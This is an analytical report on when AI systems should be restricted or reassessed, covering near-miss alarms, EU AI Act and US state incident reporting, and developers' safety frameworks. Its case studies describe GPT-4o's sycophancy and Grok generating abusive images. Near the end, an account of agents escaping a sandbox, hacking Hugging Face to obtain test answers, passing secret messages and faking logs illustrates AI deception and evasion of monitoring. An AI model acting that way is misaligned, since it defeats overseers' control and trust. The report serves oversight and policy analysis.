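Some events justify a restriction before anyone has worked out the cause, because waiting could expose more people and the restriction is easy to reverse. Guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, published in May 2026 and quoted by TinyFish, tells organisations that use agents to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the support agent, one occurrence of any of these would be enough:

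| Event | Interim measure |
|---|---|
| One tenant's record enters a conversation with another tenant's shopper | Cut the agent's access to order records for all tenants |
| The agent pays a refund over €100 without approval | Send every refund to a person, or hold it |
| Someone releases a version without the required review | Return to the last approved version |
| The logs show that a safeguard was switched off | Disable the function that it protected |

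The first restriction covers all tenants because they share the same code. Shoppers could still ask the agent about opening hours and delivery charges.

Reassessment can wait after a near miss if the planned safeguard stopped it. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If the refund tool rejects an unapproved payment, the approval check has worked, and the attempt is mainly evidence about the agent. But if the agent retrieves another tenant's order and the shopper closes the chat before the reply appears, the separation between tenants has failed and only luck prevented a disclosure. The firm should treat that as a failure, and do the same when a second safeguard catches what the first one missed, because the system was approved on the assumption that both were working.

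The firm can pool the remaining near misses, such as a draft reply that mentions the wrong shop's returns policy, and set an alarm on their number, as it does for complaints. If staff normally report four a month, an alarm set at nine would go off by chance in 2 per cent of months, and in 84 per cent of months if the rate tripled. The firm should also look for a shared cause when there are fewer than nine reports, because three about the same search index matter more than eight unrelated ones.

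### Showing that the control works again

Correcting a line of code provides evidence about only one fault. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so testing a few typical requests is inadequate.

To test the refund gate, the firm can send payments that the gate should reject and count how many pass. If none of *n* independent attempts passes, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is 1 per cent after 300 attempts and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. At 300 large refunds a month, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about one unapproved payment every three months. The attempts have to resemble real ones and should include every type of refund, or the test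 will have the same kind of gap as the gate that did not cover store credit.

The tl;dv case suggests that complete coverage matters more than a large sample when testing tenant separation. The firm could place a fictitious order in each tenant's data and then try to reach it from every other tenant, through each of the six components in the table above. With 40 tenants, that makes 40 × 39 × 6 = 9,360 checks, which a script can run overnight and again after each release. The firm should also put the original fault back into a private copy of the system and confirm that the script finds it, because a test that passes both the broken and repaired versions can't show that the repair worked.

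The agent can then return in steps, for example with order lookup for one willing tenant before the rest.

### When escalation discourages reporting

Automatic consequences can discourage reporting. If every report suspends the agent, an engineer who notices something odd knows that reporting it will stop the service for 40 tenants and annoy several colleagues. The engineer may decide that it is probably nothing and not report it.

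A fall in reporting can cause the alarm to miss a real increase in near misses. If staff report only half of them, a tripled rate produces six reports a month instead of twelve, and an alarm set at nine catches it in 15 per cent of months instead of 84. Lowering the threshold would help only if the firm knew that reporting had halved, and it cannot tell from the figures alone whether staff are reporting less or near misses have become rarer.

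Companies face a similar incentive because, as Hoefer points out, a candid incident report can reveal what engineers knew and when. That information helps prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own accidental violations, but not for crimes or accidents.

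Leaving every response to a manager's judgement is also risky, because the manager's own launch date may depend on the decision. For unapproved payments and leaks of data between customers, automatically restricting the agent is justified despite its drawbacks. Software should detect these events wherever it can, so that the restriction does not depend on someone reporting them. Staff can report near misses to someone outside the product team, who replies within a working day and may choose to restrict the agent. The firm can promise not to punish honest reports while still treating a deliberately skipped review as misconduct.

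The firm can also test whether people are reporting anomalies. If it plants ten harmless ones over a quarter and people report only three, its count of near misses is probably far too low.

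## Which harmful outputs should reopen a decision to deploy?

A harmful output should lead to reassessment if a second one like it would be unacceptable, if similar outputs have become more frequent than the approver accepted, or if the original assessment missed that kind of harm. Most harmful outputs meet none of these conditions. The support-agent firm's approver expected some wrong answers, so the firm need not reassess after one wrong delivery date.

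### Severity, frequency and foresight

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, in the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. An approver has to estimate both before deployment, and can only do so for harms that somebody has thought of. The support agent might produce any of these outputs:

| Output | Severity | Did the approver foresee it? | Response |
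|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong delivery date | Minor | Yes | Decide whether to reassess when the rate passes its limit |
| A mistaken refund of €60 | Minor | Yes | The same |
| Advice to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases toxic gas | Severe | No | Restrict the agent and reassess after one case |
| A guess, based on past orders, that a shopper is pregnant | Usually minor | No | Find out what else the assessment missed |

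Minor errors that the approver foresaw should reopen the decision only when their rate exceeds a limit, such as the monthly complaint limit based on the Poisson distribution. One severe event can be enough, because somebody could be injured if the firm waits for a second, and because the first may show that the original estimate was wrong. Suppose the approver estimated that the agent would give dangerous advice once in 10 million conversations, and it does so within the first 10,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would be 0.1 per cent. After 20 million conversations, one such reply would be unsurprising, though the firm should still check whether it could have prevented the reply.

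The pregnancy guess may matter more than another mistaken refund, even if it upsets only one shopper. The refund is already in the approver's estimate. The guess shows that the list of possible harms was incomplete, and the next missing item may be worse. A method devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough idea of how incomplete the list is:

*chance that the next harmful output is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all harmful outputs seen*

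Suppose the firm has logged 50 harmful outputs. Forty-six belong to kinds it has seen several times, and each of the other four is the only example of its kind. The chance that the next harmful output will be of a new kind is then about 4 ÷ 50, or 8 per cent. This estimate assumes that use of the agent stays much the same, and it does not show how severe the new harm will be.

Failing to foresee a harm does not always excuse the provider. The Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If the assessment omitted a predictable harm, the provider should review its assessment process as well as the system.

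### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The Act's reporting rules depend mainly on severity. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
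- serious harm to property or the environment

Ten thousand minor errors would not normally meet this definition, and neither would a near miss. The definition also applies whether or not the provider foresaw the harm. A firm that uses it as the only trigger for reassessment would therefore miss three of the four rows in the table above: the unexpected guess, the rising rate of wrong delivery dates, and the rising rate of mistaken refunds. It would also miss the bleach advice if the shopper ignored it.

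The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that occurs through someone else's decision. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the provider may have to report the patient's injury even though the doctor made the final diagnosis. The European Commission's draft guidance reads the word this broadly. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the draft to 26 September 2025. That draft still appears to be the latest version. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that Latvia's central bank has updated since the Act's amendment in July 2026, still lists it as a draft.

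Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, to check that it still complies with the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The vendors of the hospital's connected systems would therefore have some duty to examine how an update to one affects the others.

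### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several EU countries | 2 days |
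| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A slow deployer could use up much of the provider's time to report. Suppose an employer discovers on 3 March that its recruitment tool has unlawfully rejected every applicant over 50, but doesn't tell the provider until 13 March. If the reporting period starts when the employer becomes aware, the provider has until 18 March to report.

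Latvijas Banka gives this duty the same start dates as the other high-risk rules, 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* still shows the original date of 2 August 2026. The dates differ because the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but does not list Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed provisions. Those articles may therefore formally apply already, but they cover no high-risk systems until the classification rules take effect.

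The exemption for older systems may also cover this duty, so a vendor that released its recruitment tool before the start date and never significantly changes the design might never have to report under Article 73.

### Why a report does not reassess the system

After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident, assess its risk and take corrective action. None of these steps requires anyone to reconsider whether the system should stay in use. Suppose the recruitment tool rejected older applicants because it misread dates of birth before 1976. The vendor could report the fault, correct the date format and meet the article's requirements without asking why its tests for age bias missed the problem or whether they missed others.

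The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it can order more than the vendor proposes. But it starts with the vendor's account of the incident. The vendor should therefore send the same file and the original test results to the person who approved the tool, and ask for a decision. If the repair affects compliance and the vendor did not plan for it, the tool may also need a new conformity assessment.

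During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can still suspend the system. Keeping an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs would let the provider repair the live system without destroying the evidence.

Article 73 would probably not have covered either of the cases below, because general chatbots are not usually high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes the Commission template they use to report a root-cause analysis and any relevant pattern of near misses. This is closer to the evidence a reassessment needs, but the regulator that receives it does not make the company's deployment decision.

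### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests look good and people in a small trial like the update. Some expert testers say the model feels "slightly" off. OpenAI decides to release it. |
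| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update. |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday 27 April they conclude that the behaviour does not meet expectations. |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the harm. |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts returning to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its explanation and changes to its release process. |

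The expert testers gave the clearest warning, but OpenAI overruled them because the trial's results were positive. Those results were a poor measure of this kind of harm, because people often like agreeable answers, so approval can rise as a model becomes more sycophantic. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

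Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but OpenAI did not test for it before release. OpenAI also wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. That change was a reason to reassess the deployment before the update, because flattery does more damage when someone asks whether to stop taking medication than when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

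A small trial can also miss a rare harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it could harm 5,000 of them. A trial with 100,000 people would have a 37 per cent chance of including no such case, and average ratings would not reveal a single case. This harm rate is hypothetical, since OpenAI did not say how many people the GPT‑4o update hurt.

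OpenAI responded well once the update was public. It applied a quick interim measure, restored the old version and then reviewed how it had made the decision. It promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an opt-in trial before release, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The rollback returned users to behaviour that OpenAI knew better and considered more balanced, but that version had also gone through a release process with no dedicated sycophancy test. A full reassessment would have tested it too.

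### Grok's edited photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress that person. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

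That number is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of images posted over 11 days. The true figure could be lower. Even if it were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have produced about 200 such images a day, and one should have been enough to stop the feature.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Verge reports that xAI's new video tool made nude clips of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. |
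| Late December | X makes it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok, and requests to undress people spread. |
| Start of January 2026 | X warns that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face consequences. |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers. |
| By 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opens an investigation. |
| 14 January | X says it has blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. |
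| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation. |

The August report concerned a different tool, but it showed that xAI's safeguards against sexual images of real people were weak. Apps that undress people in photographs were also well known by then, so the misuse was foreseeable. X's first public response focused on the users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that they would "suffer the same consequences" as they would for other illegal content. Punishing users may be justified, but it doesn't settle whether the feature should be available.

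Limiting the feature to subscribers was the wrong kind of measure for a harm where a single case is unacceptable, because it reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but not the severity of each image. X announced a block on the edits themselves about three weeks after the late-December surge, whereas OpenAI began rolling back its update four days after starting to release it.

The EU's Digital Services Act already contained a trigger for reassessment. It requires the largest online platforms to assess risks every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. Vergnolle argues that the Act's risk framework should have helped prevent the scandal, and treats the investigation as a test of whether Europe enforces its existing rules.

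It is harder to tell what changed inside xAI. The company restricted the product but does not appear to have published an account like OpenAI's of how it approved the feature or whether it changed its release process. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. This suggests that the cleanup was incomplete, though hosting old images does not prove that Grok was still making new ones. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

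Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains. An approver in the EU can no longer weigh this kind of harm against a product's benefits.

### Complaints, lawsuits and the press

User complaints are usually the first evidence of a harmful output, but people only complain about harms they notice and dislike. Complaints exposed the problem with GPT-4o's flattery because many users found it absurd. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. A person who believes a delusion is unlikely to complain when the model supports it, so relatives, doctors and outside testers may be better sources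 of evidence about this harm.

Lawsuits come much later, sometimes a year or more after the event, but they can contain detailed evidence such as whole conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies liability for his death. Other families have since sued over suicides and delusions, and several US states sued the company in 2026.

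A company that receives such a claim can investigate before there is a verdict. It can find the conversation in its logs, check which version and safeguards were running, and search for similar conversations. A court may take years to decide whether the company is liable for what happened, but the approver needs to know whether the current system could do the same thing again. A company might win its case on a legal point and still have good reason to change the product.

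The company should check press reports in the same way. Journalists choose striking examples, so ten articles about one behaviour do not show that it is common. But a reporter who publishes the exact prompt gives the company a test it can run in minutes. If the harm is severe and the prompt still produces it on the current version, the company has enough evidence to restrict the feature.

Repeated warnings should also count against an old assessment. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) addressed scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The case is about advertising rather than harmful AI outputs, though some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified the risk but failed to learn from experience over its first four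 annual risk reports, which Meta can still contest. If the findings hold, they show that a company can reassess a risk on schedule every year and still change too little.

### Under-reporting and growth

The Commission also found that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting scam advertisements. A poor reporting tool makes a product look safer, because fewer people manage to complain. Companies may also have reasons not to look hard for problems. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a New York law on the most capable models encourages some companies to avoid reporting incidents. They recommend making reports easier to submit and setting common standards for them. They also point out that a developer has difficulty seeing what goes wrong when people run a model with published weights on their own computers.

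A firm that holds its own logs can estimate how many harmful replies it misses by reading a random sample. Suppose the support agent has 100,000 conversations in a quarter and shoppers complain about 20 harmful replies. Staff read 2,000 conversations chosen at random and find eight harmful replies, which suggests about 400 in total, so shoppers would be reporting only one in twenty. With only eight cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 790, but even the lowest figure is more than eight times the number of complaints.

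The reporting rate can also change while the agent stays the same. If the firm adds a visible "report this answer" button, or a newspaper writes about the agent, complaints may triple even if harmful replies are no more common. Repeating the random sample would show whether the agent had become worse.

Changes in usage also make raw counts misleading. If complaints rise from 10 to 16 a month while conversations double from 20,000 to 40,000, the rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 per thousand. An alarm based on the raw count might go off even though the agent has improved. If the number of conversations halves and the count stays the same, the complaint rate has doubled.

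For severe harm, the baseline should limit the expected number of events as well as their rate, because growth in use increases the number of people hurt even if the system does not change. An approver might accept one dangerous reply per 10 million conversations for a product that expects 10 million conversations a year, or about one such reply a year. If use grows to 500 million conversations a year, the same rate produces about 50, and an alarm based on the rate will not go off. The baseline should also state the volume of use at which someone must review the approval.

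## When must developers of the most capable models reassess them?

Developers who follow the EU's code of practice must reassess a leading model before releasing it, after a material change in the model or its use, and in most cases every six months. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require less. Developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the state about the most serious incidents, but they decide which modifications are substantial.

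These rules depend on what the model can do, whether its safeguards still work, and how long ago anyone last checked. They cannot start from an intended purpose, because a general-purpose model has no single one. The support-agent firm can compare what its agent does with two approved tasks, but the developer of the underlying model may have thousands of customers, who use it to write code, tutor children or look for software flaws. No list of uses would show when that model had left its approved scope.

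### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

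Throughout a model's life, a signatory runs light tests, often automated, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It might define these points by date, training compute, stage of development, who has access, computing power used per answer, or the tools the model can use. If the tests, monitoring or an incident suggest a problem, the signatory must investigate more broadly or carry out a full assessment.

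In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It records the result in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory must justify its decision to go ahead. It must also name the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold", so in effect each signatory sets some of its own triggers for reassessment before release.

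After release, the signatory must repeat the full assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". It can reuse any part of the old assessment that still applies. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

| The Code's wording | What might meet it |
|---|---|
| One of the conditions named in the report "has materialised" | The report assumed that a filter would stop most requests for help with weapons, and testers now get past it easily |
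| "the model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially" | Further training, a new tool, or more computing power per answer |
| Its "use and/or integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially" | Customers begin to connect a chat model to factory controls |
| "serious incidents and/or near misses involving the model or a similar model" | A rival's model with similar abilities breaks out of a test |
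| "developments have occurred that materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted" | Researchers show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do. The fourth row covers more than most incident rules because it includes near misses and similar models. One company's accident can therefore oblige its competitors to review their own reports.

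The deadlines depend on what caused the update. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. For updates with any other cause, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" and sets no outer limit. A failed safeguard seems to need the stricter deadline, since people are already using the model. The Code partly compensates by requiring a signatory to restrict or withdraw a model, as necessary, once it finds the risks unacceptable. The AI Office must receive an updated report within five business days of the company's final approval, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 business days for the rest.

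The Code sets the same deadlines for reporting serious incidents as Article 73 sets for high-risk systems (two, ten and 15 days), and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must update the report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

### The six-month update

Even if nothing has visibly gone wrong, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

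- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model is as safe as, or safer than, an already assessed reference model for every systemic risk

Industry critics object that reporting every six months is not based on risk. They argue that a model that has barely changed takes up as much of safety staff's time as one that has just learned to find software flaws, and that those staff could be testing the next release. The exceptions address much of this objection, because a model that has not changed at all needs no periodic update.

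A fixed date still has advantages. Every other trigger requires the developer to notice something and admit that it is material, whereas the AI Office can tell from the date alone that a report is late. Regular reports may also improve testing. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has argued that regular reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a launch.

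The first exception is probably too generous. A model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if someone publishes a reliable way around its safeguards. The fifth ground in the table should cover that, but only if the developer notices the increased danger. The six-month date exists for cases where the developer does not. An old model may also stop counting among the company's most capable once newer ones overtake it, and the periodic duty then lapses even if millions of people still use the model.

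The burden of a fixed interval also depends on how many models it covers. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the Act's compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Two hundred models on a six-month cycle would produce 400 updates a year, more than one a day for the AI Office to read. The chairs propose reserving the duties for the most advanced models, by raising the threshold if necessary.

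### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can exceed this threshold after its release. Several duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), as does Illinois's SB 315.

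| State | New or substantially modified model | Critical safety incident | Passage of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public report by the day of release | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly framework review; summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months |
| New York | As in California | Report within 72 hours | Broadly as in California |
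| Illinois | As in California | Report within 72 hours | Yearly framework update; periodic internal-use summaries; yearly outside audit from 2028 |

In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that the incident happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish.

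California does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it decides which modifications require a new report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same arrangement in New York. The report summarises any assessments of catastrophic risk that the framework required. If the framework does not require a new assessment after an update, these provisions do not require one either.

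SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company writes that it will retest a model after every major tool upgrade, skipping the test breaks the law. The company can loosen or delete that commitment, but it must publish any materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent of Illinois's independent audits. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act and explain each deviation. These reports should expose a company that ignores its own triggers for reassessment, though they may do less about a company whose triggers are weak but carefully followed.

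### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much these laws leave out. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. As Arnold and Llerena recount, the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

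The three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Two of these involve death or injury, caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights or by loss of control. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a term that SB 53 reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach fits none of them. The remaining category requires no harm, but every one of its conditions has to be met:

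| Condition | Evidence from the incident |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | They escaped the sandbox, and false logs make monitoring harder |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception |
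| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed: the agents attacked a real company without instructions, but the damage was limited |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes an office spokesperson as adding that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

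Snow spoke before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their investigation in late August. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. The faked logs are much better evidence of deception than anything public in July, so the first three conditions now look easier to meet. The last condition is still doubtful. These agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability make such attacks more dangerous, and this one fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

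The deeper problem is that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, until someone has investigated, yet the report is supposed to give the government the information to start with. Shorter deadlines would not help, because a 72-hour limit is no stricter in practice than a 15-day one if it applies to no known case. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition.

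Despite the Code's five-day limit, Fischer and Presta consider it uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the hack in Europe at all. The Code lists cyberattacks among the events to report, but it gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to harm such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. OpenAI did report the hack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

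The Code's rule on Model Reports suits this case better. If the hack was not a serious incident, it was arguably at least a near miss, and either can be grounds for an update. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, OpenAI would need to consider whether the hack materially undermined its reasons for considering that model's risks acceptable. OpenAI could argue that customers never get the model with its filters off. Its safety case would then depend more on those filters than before, and OpenAI should test them accordingly for the updated report.

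### Below the reporting threshold

An event that a company need not report can still call for reassessment. In this case, containment failed and the agents did something their developer had not expected. OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the company wrote that it needed to strengthen its cyber protections during evaluations and its monitoring of internal tests.

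A rule requiring reassessment after near misses might have prompted one earlier. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. Outsiders cannot judge how clear that warning was, because METR and Redwood agreed to examine only 18 days in June and July, and not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. A state office found nothing reportable in the attack. Three months later, on 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports.

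Several proposals would widen the definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and independent investigations of the more serious ones. It would also require developers to plan a fix for each failure, and someone to check that they carry it out. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

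The spokesperson's objection has some merit, because a state office that received a report of every minor security fault would struggle to find the important ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest reserving rapid reports for emergencies, collecting the rest periodically and letting companies combine and anonymise them. They would judge an event by whether it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a safety failure, and the Hugging Face breach met all three criteria.

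Internal use needs particular attention because the strongest model in the test had no outside customers. Under SB 53, using a model internally does not count as deploying it, so its developer did not have to publish a report. The state receives summaries of "any assessment" of internal risks, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty can give companies an incentive to assess less.

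### What developers promise themselves

The laws rely heavily on developers' own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The earliest versions of all three set a numerical trigger for reassessment based on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

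| Developer | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 2024: a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements. February 2026: risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI | 2023: test after every doubling of effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: new frontier models, significant changes in how a model is deployed, and updates with unexpectedly large gains |
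| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test after every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | From 2025: regular tests, with no published multiple or interval |

Dropping a compute multiple can be reasonable, because developers now gain much of a model's ability from tools and longer reasoning, and a rule that counted only training compute could miss both. OpenAI's 2025 wording covers a released model that gains significant new features, which its earlier doubling rule did not. But outsiders have no way to check whether a company noticed every "significant" change, whereas they could in principle check whether it had tested after each doubling.

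Other revisions are harder to defend. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, so a sharp rise in a model's ability to persuade no longer triggers safeguards under its framework. Harmful manipulation is still one of the EU Code's four risks. OpenAI's revision also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped a promise to stop training more dangerous models until suitable safeguards were ready. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies' safety practices, has warned that many leading developers are quietly retreating from their commitments.

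### How long a safety case lasts

Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, a test score set below the level it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either. The gap between the two scores therefore has to satisfy

*gap ≥ fastest expected monthly gain × months until the next test.*

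Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 60, tests take place every four months, and models gain at most two points a month. The developer can then set its alert at 52. If progress doubles to four points a month, a model that scores 51 will pass 60 in a little over two months, long before the next test is due. A developer that relies on such a gap also needs to reassess its models if it finds evidence that progress has become faster than it assumed.

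The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to this weakness in April 2026. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a developer state and justify how long its case remains valid, and explain which observed behaviour would invalidate it. This is very similar to the EU Code's requirement to name the conditions that end a justification.

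DeepMind's argument implies some of those triggers. The company claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The developer should reassess as soon as a later model acquires either ability, because the argument would then depend entirely on the model lacking the other.

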